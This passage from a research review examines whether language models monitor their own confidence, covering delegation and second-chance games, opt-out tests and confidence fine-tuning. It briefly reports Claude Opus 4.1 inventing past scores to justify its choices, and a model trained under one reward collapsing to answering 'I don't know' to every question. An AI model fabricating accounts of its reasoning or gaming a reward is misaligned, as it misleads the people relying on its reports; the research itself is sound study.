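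Park and colleagues conclude that the reports depend on newly acquired knowledge and not on familiar cues. The experiment supports this for cues that were familiar before the fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning made half of the questions familiar, and the model's accuracy of about 51% suggests that its right answers came mostly from that half. The model may have recognised questions it had seen before. For this reason, the design with invented people uses each name equally often.

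The model's replies were also very lopsided. Without a bias towards "yes" or "no", a type 2 d' of 0.65 would mean that its replies matched whether its answers were right on about 63% of questions. The share that Park and colleagues report is no higher than 54%. With half of the answers right, that share and a d' of 0.65 are both possible only if the model gave the same reply to about nine questions in ten, or more. Fleming and Lau's objection to type 2 d' matters most when one reply is rare. An AUROC calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", using only the questions in the taught half, would deal with both the familiarity and the lopsided replies.

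## Opt-out and delegation experiments with AI systems

Most opt-out experiments with language models use ordinary trivia or science questions, so researchers have to correct for cues in the wording that any reader could pick up. In a study that appeared in 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ackerman made these corrections and also built two games in which the model never reports its confidence.

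### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can judge how reliable the teammate is.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 3 and GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. Ackerman used 447 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA, such as when a particular video game update came out. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the GPQA set and a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA set, for four sets in all.

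Each model first answered every question in a baseline test. The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right in that test and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for topic, length and the other measured cues. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, but few did on all four question sets, and the highest correlation was 0.3.

A correlation of 0.3 improves the team's score modestly. Suppose a model and its teammate are each right on half the questions, and the model passes half of them. If it chooses which to pass at random, the team scores 50%. With a correlation of 0.3, the model is right on 65% of the questions it keeps and would have been right on 35% of those it passes, so the team scores 57.5%. If the model passed exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team would score 75%.

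Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For models that disclose their token probabilities, Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer options in the baseline test, which is high when the probability is spread across several options. The correlation between entropy and the choice to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. It makes sense that this figure is higher than the one based on correctness, since the entropy measure doesn't penalize a model whose confidence is a poor guide to the truth. In the baseline test, the probability of the top answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

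In one version of the game, Ackerman had the model first print only its decision, then showed it the question again if it had chosen to answer. The effect shrank but generally survived, so competition between the answer and the decision to pass does not fully explain it. The game was also a better test than asking the models how confident they were, because their stated confidence mostly followed public cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did.

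Public cues remain the most serious rival explanation, because the controls may miss some of them and the baseline entropy itself depends on the question's wording. For example, an unfamiliar surname could spread the model's probabilities over several options and also prompt it to pass, without the first effect causing the second. Track-record knowledge is a less plausible explanation, at least for broad subjects, because the controls include topic. Ackerman concedes that developers may have trained some models on which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, but doubts that this could explain why models from several companies succeed on obscure facts.

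### Misused cues and reluctance to pass

Some of the models' choices look like habit. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy in the baseline test, although a model should pass more often on questions it tends to get wrong. Several models passed more often when a factual question called for a number, even though they did better than average on those questions. A general impression that numbers are hard to remember would lead a model to do that, whereas a confidence signal or an accurate track record would not.

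Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices when the prompt did not restrict it to a single letter. In one case it claimed to have got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right and passed the question on, and in another it claimed 32 and answered. The prompt did not state how many it had got right, so it seems to have invented the scores to fit its decisions.

Results also differed by provider. OpenAI's four models leaned significantly towards answering in all but one of the 16 combinations of model, subject and format, and GPT-5 leaned furthest. Ackerman suspects that post-training gives models a "personality" that affects how they use whatever signal they have.

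Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both of its members working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their better member, so they would have scored higher if the model had answered every question or passed every one.

### Short answers and decision thresholds

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, examines why models seemed to do so much worse on short factual answers. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy through delegation on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. This was surprising because people can probably tell more easily at a glance whether they remember a fact than whether they can solve a physics problem.

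Question format mattered more than subject. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could see four possible answers, and the science questions were harder to judge in short-answer form. One reading is that models can recognise a right answer but can't judge their own memory without seeing one.

The report's breakdown of the errors points to more mundane causes. Some models set the wrong threshold for answering. GPT-4o answered too often on SimpleQA, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed too often. Others changed their answers between the baseline test and the game. Changing answers hurts performance more on short-answer questions, where a new guess is almost always wrong, than on four-option questions, where it is right at least a quarter of the time.

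The simple correlation between choosing to answer and having been right earlier is less sensitive to these problems. For most models, this correlation was above chance on each of the four sets, with a maximum of 0.32, and it differed much less between formats. A poor score in an opt-out game can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, much as a capuchin that doesn't mind gambling may rarely opt out. However, public cues may account for some of the 0.32 correlation.

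### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the baseline test and a message saying that its earlier answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer. A model that can work out what it would have said should avoid that option.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and the model should choose again. The score is

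lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, the lift is 0.375. Perfect performance would give 1. Many recent models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also raise its change rate without any knowledge of its earlier answer, and Ackerman tested three ways of doing so.

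| Rival strategy | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | On questions the model first got wrong, its new answers are no better than chance |
| Choosing an implausible option | Changed answers land on the model's earlier second choice no more often than chance |
| Adding random noise | The model's probabilities are more spread out in the game than in the baseline test |

Random choice could not explain the answer changes of any model with a raised change rate. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini also passed the other two tests on both multiple-choice sets. According to the interim report, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer on the factual questions, it moved to its earlier second choice 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick among the three remaining options. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also favoured their second choices, but their probabilities were more spread out in the game,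 so added noise could explain part of their success.

A model could also pass all three tests by avoiding the option most people would choose, which will often be its own earlier answer, and taking the next most plausible one. Ackerman's list doesn't include this strategy, and ruling it out would require an outside predictor of the model's first answers. The models were also most likely to change their answers when their baseline entropy was high. A model that could foresee its own answer would show the opposite pattern, failing to avoid that answer only when it was unsure what the answer would be.

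Even a perfect score would be limited evidence about confidence reports. The game tests whether a model can identify the answer it is most likely to give, and a model could do that without being able to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

### Agents that learn only from reward

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, kept much closer to the animal experiments. They asked two kinds of AI system to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity, rewarded right answers, punished wrong ones and let the systems decline to choose. They measured how often each system declined and how this changed as the stimuli became more alike. They report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty.

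One kind was the deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When an agent is trained from scratch, its training includes no human text, so it can't have learned how people talk about doubt, and the gaming problem doesn't arise. But the conditioning explanation applies in its original form, because many of these agents learn by moving the estimated value of an action towards the payoff it just earned. This is essentially the rule that Jozefowiez and colleagues gave their simulated rat.

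If the penalty for an error exceeds the reward for a right answer, the agent can learn to decline stimuli that look almost identical, much as an animal can learn to decline hard trials to avoid a time-out. It can learn this from the stimuli's appearance and the average payoff alone. If the reward and the penalty are both 1, the expected payoff from answering is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. This is never negative in a two-choice task, so a reward-maximising agent would have no reason to decline, however unsure it was. A low rate of declining can therefore reflect the payoffs.

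If an AI system declines more often when the stimuli are similar, that is weak evidence of self-monitoring, as it is in animals. Higher accuracy on the trials it chooses to answer, with difficulty held constant, would be stronger evidence. But a trained network with no added randomness gives the same output every time it sees the same image. An experimenter could make its performance vary by adding noise to its activations without changing the image. If the system then declined on the trials that the noise disrupted most, it would be responding to its own state.

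Agents like these suit transfer tests better than monkeys or chatbots do, because the experimenter knows every trial the agents have had and can choose a task that is certainly new to them.

The other systems were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They have learned from human writing, so a tendency to decline when two pictures look alike could come from how people behave. Knowledge of their own track record seems a less likely source, because *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that such models misjudge both their overall accuracy and which kinds of visual task are hard for them. It also found that the probabilities they give their own answers do follow their particular strengths and weaknesses. At least some of these models therefore seem to have a usable signal, even when they don't use it to predict their own performance.

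### Raising the cost of an error

A system can also act on uncertainty without opting out, by leaning towards the safer answer. Servajean and Servajean tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the three sentence tasks they had used to measure meta-d'. This time they did not ask for confidence. The prompt described a high risk attached to one of the two answers, to the other, or to neither.

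The measure is the criterion, the point on the evidence scale where the model switches from one answer to the other:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A criterion of 0 favours neither answer. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. DeepSeek's and Mistral's criteria also mostly shifted in the right direction, though some of each model's shifts were too small or uncertain to count.

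For example, a model with a d' of 2 and no bias (c = 0) calls 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative sentences "positive". If calling a sentence "positive" becomes risky and c rises to 0.6, those shares fall to 66% and 5%.

The simplest habit that could explain this is avoiding whichever label the prompt describes as dangerous. If the model switched a random share of its "positive" answers to "negative" until false alarms fell to 5%, it would recognise only 29% of positive sentences, and its d' would drop from 2 to about 1. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d' in 23 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions. The models must mostly have switched the answers for which they had the weakest evidence, so an indiscriminate habit doesn't explain the results.

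This is reasonable evidence that a graded signal affects the choice. But a borderline sentence, such as a half-hearted film review, is usually borderline to any reader, and the experiment did not control for this. The models could have been cautious about sentences that are ambiguous to everyone without being sensitive to their own errors in particular. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d' also changed by about 40% in two comparisons, so the warning did more than move the criterion.

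### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

The newest model in Ackerman's study dates from August 2025. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The battery has 524 items in six areas, among them learning, attention and social understanding. After most answers, the model decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on it. The main score is

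withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong, so their deltas were near zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models withdrew selectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta of these, at 39.4 points, and GPT-5.4 had 27.9.

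A general habit of answering or retracting would produce the two uniform patterns. They don't show that the models lack a confidence signal. On most items, the score didn't depend on whether a model kept or withdrew its answer, so the scoring did little to encourage careful choices. Cacioli accepts that the choice may measure response style as much as monitoring.

The high deltas also warrant caution, because accurate models give very few wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.7% on the 88 executive function items, so it made only two errors. Its delta there was 93.0 points because it withdrew both errors and 6 of its 86 right answers. Without that area, its average delta would fall from 39.4 to 26.0. Each model also saw each item only once, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

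Across all the models, accuracy and average delta have a weak positive correlation of 0.16. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and monitoring as largely inverted, but that claim is based on striking cases such as GLM-5, which ranked first for accuracy and ninth for monitoring.

The battery does not statistically control for public cues. A model that withdrew its answers to any item that looked like a trick would get a positive delta if it also did badly on trick items. That strategy would not have worked everywhere, since 17 of the 20 models got all six deliberately misleading items wrong but kept and bet on every answer. Those failures suggest that a model's monitoring can fail on the same items as its reasoning, but six items are too few to say how often.

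In the sixth area, models chose in advance whether to answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring their answers without regulating their behaviour. This interpretation may be too harsh, because a model that is right on about 90% of questions should answer directly unless it can pick out the other 10% in advance. Monkeys, too, can find some memories harder to judge before they see the test.

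Agents that gather information over several steps show clearer failures to act on a stated belief. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a task in which an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object. It reports that the untrained models often guessed a cup just after writing that the object could still be under several. Such an agent reports its uncertainty fairly well but is poor at opting out, so testing only its behaviour would underrate it.

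### Confidence and willingness to commit

Researchers who use opt-out experiments assume that a system declines to answer because its confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA. The model first answered all of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to be used when no answer was clearly correct. It chose that option 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the remaining questions right.

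The token probability of GPT-4o's original answer predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as those of difficulty, the availability of relevant text and the wording of the question. Difficulty was measured as the share of correct answers when GPT-4o answered each question 20 times with the options in different orders. This share is a nearly perfect measure of GPT-4o's track record on each question, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once token probability was included. Knowledge of its track record is therefore a poor explanation of these choices.

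The opt-outs could also reflect response competition. The option to decline was a fifth choice in the same list as the answers, so a model could pick it just because no answer attracted much probability. The results also depended on the prompt, so a model that seems unable to opt out may only need different instructions. In a later stage, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever declined with the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most declining at the highest threshold.

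In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answers a question and then, in response to another prompt, rates its confidence. It learns only later that it can either commit to the answer, which will go to a user, or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted that choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

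In four models that answered without reasoning first, verbal confidence ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The median difference for token probabilities was only 0.02. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, the median difference for verbal confidence was 0.16.

The gap alone proves little, because a model could show it even if its stated confidence were an honest estimate of its chance of being right. If such a model committed whenever that estimate was above 70%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly but correctness imperfectly, since some answers given 80% confidence would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from verbal confidence everything that token probability could predict, removed from token probability everything that verbal confidence could predict, and tested what was left of each. The table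 gives the median AUROC for the models that did not reason first.

| Measure | Predicts committing or declining | Predicts right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, with token probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, with verbal confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Verbal confidence thus helps predict whether the model will stand by its answer, even after accounting for token probability, but it adds almost no information about whether the answer is right. This analysis assumes that token probability is a good measure of the model's evidence. That is plausible for these models but not for the reasoning models, where verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases Kumaran could compare.

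Kumaran calls the extra component commit-readiness. It is an internal state, since probes on Gemma 4 31B predicted whether the model would later decline with an AUROC of 0.94, using activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of declining. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Altering related activations in Gemma 4 also changed how often the model declined.

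This state could still come from a trained habit. Post-training might have taught the model to stand by certain kinds of answer and back away from others, whether or not they tend to be right. Features of the question can't explain much of it, because the same probes reached only 0.68 on activations from the end of the question. But answers also have public features, such as an exact date or an unfamiliar name. A model might back away from any answer containing one of these, and that habit would become visible only after it had answered.

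Kumaran's result makes agreement between a model's confidence reports and its behaviour weaker evidence of self-monitoring. If a model reports low confidence and then declines to answer, both responses may come from its readiness to commit to an answer, which may have little to do with its chance of being right. To the extent that this readiness is unrelated to correctness, it isn't a confidence signal in the sense used here, and an opt-out based on it would not be self-monitoring.

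## What confidence training teaches and how far it transfers

Most opt-out experiments use models as their developers released them. Researchers can also train a model to report its confidence and then test what it learned, which gives them some of the control over training history that animal researchers have. Training usually makes the reports more accurate. A habit tied to familiar questions should transfer poorly to new topics and new ways of responding, so testing whether the improvement transfers gives evidence about what the training strengthened.

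### Before and after post-training

Ordinary post-training can make a model's confidence less accurate as a side effect. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained on human preferences may lose calibration in their token probabilities as they get better at following instructions. That would fit with what Steyvers and Peters describe, a bias in human preferences against uncertain answers.

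Park and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 1.5B answered about 43% of trivia questions correctly both before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions, but its type 2 d', their measure of discrimination, was 0.44 before and 0.20 after. The model seems to have kept its knowledge while its confidence reports became less informative. However, this is one small model, and Park and colleagues used the two versions as starting points for different experiments, not as a controlled comparison. Despite its poor discrimination, the tuned version was only modestly overconfident, claiming to know 54% of the answers.

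In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found much greater overconfidence in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model's confidence reports clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on school maths problems was 0.75. An ordinary user would see a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, because the researchers made the test unusually hard by removing many of the questions on which the model always gave the same answer. The figures describe only the finished model, so they don't show which stage of training produced the overconfidence.

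### Training targets from repeated answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) started the research on training models to predict whether they know an answer. This training needs a target for every question, but nobody can look up how confident a model should be.

Steyvers and colleagues built their targets from repeated answers. They asked the model each question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and took the share of answers that matched the most common one. This share, s, is a measure of output consistency, which is how strongly a model's possible answers concentrate on one option. They then looked up how often the model was right on questions with the same score, and added a little random noise:

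target confidence = a(s) + ε

Here a(s) is the accuracy at that score and ε is the noise, at most 0.05 in either direction. In the paper's example from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, a model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. The training data then pairs that answer with a confidence of about 0.35.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini. The first three rows are for models trained on other questions from the set they were tested on, and the last three are for a single model trained on all three sets.

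| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A habit could account for most of the fall in ECE. A model that reports about 0.90 and has an ECE of 0.75 must be right roughly 15% of the time. If it learned to print "0.15" after every maths problem, its ECE would drop almost to zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, though, so the rise from 0.53 to 0.76 needs a different explanation.

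Steyvers and colleagues separated the two effects by training another version on the raw consistency scores, without converting them to accuracy, so its training data contained no information about which answers were right. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.79, slightly higher than with the conversion, but its ECE was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The model had learned to rank its answers by how consistently it gave them, and the accuracy information only set the scale of its confidence reports.

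A model's choice of confidence values is just as easy to train. GPT-4.1-mini used 12 different values on TriviaQA without the added noise and 81 with it, but discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was practically the same. Training can therefore largely remove the habit of reporting round numbers that Dai and Wang found, without making the reports any more informative.

The model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones transferred to new domains better than its calibration did. AUROC, which measures this ability, rose on all three unfamiliar datasets, by an average of 0.05 compared with 0.17 on familiar ones. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse even though AUROC improved. The model's accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain the gains.

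Trained confidence reports might still rely on public cues. Any model tends to give scattered answers to an obscure question, so a model could learn to recognise such questions without consulting its own state. Steyvers and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before confidence training, which cannot show whether the trained model is monitoring its own state or recognising this kind of question.

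### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also used a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The training target was the question with the higher consistency score.

Transfer between these tasks is more informative than transfer to a new subject. A model that moves from trivia to law still gives a number after its answer, so it can still apply a learned link between difficult-looking questions and low numbers. A comparison requires no number, so better habits in giving numbers would not help. But if training had improved a single estimate that the model uses whenever confidence matters, the comparisons should improve too, because a model that would now give one question 0.8 and another 0.3 only has to choose the first.

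Neither kind of training helped overall with the other task. Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons changed its AUROC for rating single answers by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01). After training on ratings, the model's choices in the comparison task agreed slightly less often with the consistency scores. It was no better overall at picking the question it got right, although it improved on the medical and legal sets. Llama 3.1 70B showed similarly little transfer.

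Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the tasks as distinct routines and not as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. That may be right, but two features of the design weaken the inference. The main tests of transfer between tasks used the three unfamiliar datasets, so the task and the subject changed together. Even direct training on ratings raised AUROC by only 0.05 there, which left little improvement to pass on. (The confidence interval does exclude a gain that large.)

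The timing of the report also changed. In the rating task, the model answers and then reports its confidence, but in the comparison task it chooses between two questions before answering either. Training on ratings could teach a model to use a signal that is available only after it answers. Such a model would be monitoring itself, but the training wouldn't help it in the comparison task. Similarly, opting out improved the accuracy of Hampton's monkeys more when the test was in view.

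Training on both tasks together produced better ratings than training on ratings alone. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for ratings on the three unfamiliar sets was 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, compared with 0.73, 0.75 and 0.63. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages partly shared representations of uncertainty, but extra and more varied practice could produce the same gain. Llama's ratings also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

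### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

In most tests, a model that answers consistently is also usually right, so a confidence report that tracks either consistency or accuracy will appear to track both. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two. They trained ten open models, most with fewer than ten billion weights, on five sets of multiple-choice questions: versions of MMLU-Pro with four and ten options, a medical set with four, and generated arithmetic problems with four and ten. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might train on pharmacology and surgery, for example, and be tested on ophthalmology.

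For each question, Yax and colleagues counted the probability that the model gave to the right option as its accuracy. They calculated output consistency from the full set of probabilities:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, even if that option is wrong.

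The model had to estimate its accuracy before answering. Following Kadavath and colleagues, the researchers read the estimate from a linear probe instead of asking for a written percentage, and trained the probe together with a small set of extra weights inside the network. On the held-out topics, the average correlation between estimated and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

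The improvement appeared in every model and dataset, but its size is hard to interpret. The 0.04 is for written percentages and the 0.73 is for a probe, so the response format changed along with the training, as Yax and colleagues acknowledge. Training a probe on the unmodified network would have shown how much of the information was already in the network before confidence training.

Across the ten models, the trained estimates correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on the science and medical sets, by an average of 0.12. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy, by an average of 0.27. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation on the medical set was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, while on arithmetic it was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

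This is probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. The held-out topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the models had trained on addition and subtraction with single digits and on multiplication by larger numbers. The medical training set had no topics as closely related to ophthalmology. The estimates of the models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency on the science and medical tests.

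Yax and colleagues then measured each test question's distance from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. At greater distances, the estimate was closer to consistency and further from accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

The two patterns also appeared at different points in training. On science and medical questions, the estimates followed consistency early on. With more training, they came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

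### How a confidently wrong answer looks

Suppose a model answers three medical questions with four options each. On the first, it gives 94% of its probability to the right option and 2% to each of the others. On the second, it gives 94% to a wrong option and 2% to the right one. On the third, it gives each option 25%.

| Question | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 94% on the right option | 0.94 | 0.79 |
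| 94% on a wrong option | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

The confident right answer and the confident wrong one have the same consistency. If 80% of the model's answers at that level of consistency are right, the best estimate from consistency alone is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76, for both. That is a little low for the right answer and far too high for the wrong one.

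Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on the medical questions. Its estimates were close to the truth when it strongly favoured the right option, but much too high on many questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. The estimates also never fell below 25%. A predictor that uses only consistency has no basis for a lower estimate, because its worst case is an even split among the four options, where accuracy is 25%. An estimate of 2% would require evidence that the model's preferred option is wrong. On the first-order account, confidence has the same kind of floor, at 50% for a choice between two options.

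Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect errors it learned from falsehoods in its training text, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If so, teaching a model to report its confidence will help users with questions the model is unsure about but do little to flag misconceptions it has learned well.

### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues describe the two patterns as different forms of metacognition. When estimates follow consistency, they say, the model is reading a property of its own internal state, which is first-person metacognition. When estimates follow accuracy, the model has learned from examples how well it performs on certain topics, as an outside observer could, which is third-person metacognition. In this report's terms, the first would be self-monitoring and the second track-record knowledge.

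Some evidence supports the first-person reading. The probe's estimates tracked consistency in every domain, which topic-specific knowledge would not explain. A probe at the end of the network could have picked up consistency from the final output, where it is easy to calculate, but the estimates still tracked it when the researchers moved the probe to the middle. For Qwen3.5-9B, the middle probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with consistency on the medical questions.

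But Yax and colleagues did not compare the trained models with an outside predictor. Such a predictor could tell from difficult wording that a model is likely to answer inconsistently. A general sense of difficulty would also transfer between subjects and could already be present halfway through the network. A correlation of 0.94 seems high for an estimate based on wording alone, but we don't know how high an outside predictor could get. The researchers could have tested this by training one of the ten available models to predict another's consistency.

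It is also unclear which model's state the trained network reads. The extra weights left it unable to answer questions, so the accuracy and consistency figures come from the original model and the estimates come from an altered copy. This is a slightly odd case of self-report, although the copy still contains the original's weights and may go through much of the same computation.

A bigger problem for the third-person reading is that knowing one's overall accuracy at single-digit multiplication gives the same figure for every question, and a constant figure cannot have a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on individual questions. Something in the network must have distinguished the problems the original model got right from those it got wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that what the network learned about accuracy on closely related questions carried over, which could work if the errors follow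 a regular pattern.

The copy may instead have learned arithmetic. It trained on 108,000 problems, and every target was the probability of the correct option, so identifying that option would have made the targets much easier to predict. A copy that had become better at multiplication than the original could recognise a confident mistake by knowing the answer, without self-monitoring or a track record. The accuracy pattern mostly disappeared when the probe was in the middle of the network, which also fits this explanation, since working out a product may need the later layers.

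If a model's confidence estimates on questions far from its training data come from its own consistency, they can still count as self-monitoring even though they miss errors the model makes consistently. Consistency is an internal state that varies with the chance of being right, at least where the model knows the subject reasonably well. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in perceptual judgements also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

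### What the training rewards

Other fine-tuning studies report anything from broad transfer to none, and part of the disagreement comes from what they reward. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with repeated answers. Their model answers each question once and states a percentage, and the training penalises it by

penalty = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

where q_i is the probability that the model gives to printing the figure i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answers of some kind are right 70% of the time. A model that always reports 70% for them has an average penalty of 0.21, and one that always reports 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. No other figure does better than 70%.

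The penalty does not depend on where the estimate comes from. Li and colleagues used it to train a model based on Llama 3.1 8B to rate GPT-4o's answers without access to GPT-4o's internal states. The trained model's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. This is weak evidence that an outside model rates answers better than the model that wrote them, because about three-quarters of the difference came from one of the five question sets and GPT-4o had no equivalent training. But the result shows that the same training can produce useful confidence ratings without any self-monitoring.

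In reinforcement learning, researchers can build a similar penalty into the reward. Wang and colleagues start from a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. Like the credit for right answers in Park and colleagues' reward, the first term keeps the model from answering wrongly on purpose. When Park and colleagues left that credit out, their model soon replied "I don't know" to every question, and they had to slow the training down to get a usable one.

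R-Tuning, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, can produce a habit that looks like successful self-monitoring. Park and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had not had instruction training. The model's score on R-Tuning's own measure rose from 15% to 93%, but its type 2 d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24. After R-Tuning, the model answered 21% of questions correctly, and its claims about what it knew were right for 78% of questions, compared with 79% for a model that always claimed ignorance.

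The learning method matters too. Park and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5 1.5B to say whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, including PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning. Their own method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on its answers and its reports, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The last column shows how often the model's choice between answering and saying "I don't know" matched its accuracy, in a format that none of the methods used in training.

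| Training | Type 2 d' in the trained format | Match in the "I don't know" format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 52% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 52% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 55% |
| Evolution strategy | 0.93 | 65% |

GRPO achieved much of the improvement in the trained format, but little of it transferred to the new one. It did somewhat better with the larger Qwen2.5 3B, where the match rose from 60% to 65%, well below the 78% that the evolution strategy reached.

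Even the evolution strategy seems to have worked largely by getting the model to use information it already had. Before training, the probabilities behind the 1.5B model's "yes" and "no" replies gave an AUROC of 0.67. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed normal curves of equal width, that would correspond to a d' of about 0.63, three times the 0.20 calculated from the replies themselves. After training, the AUROC was 0.75, equivalent to a d' of about 0.96, and the replies reached 0.93. By these estimates, more than half of the improvement in the replies came from narrowing the gap between them and the probabilities. The assumption about normal curves is doubtful, as Fleming and Lau warn, so this share is approximate.

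### How far the new questions are from the old ones

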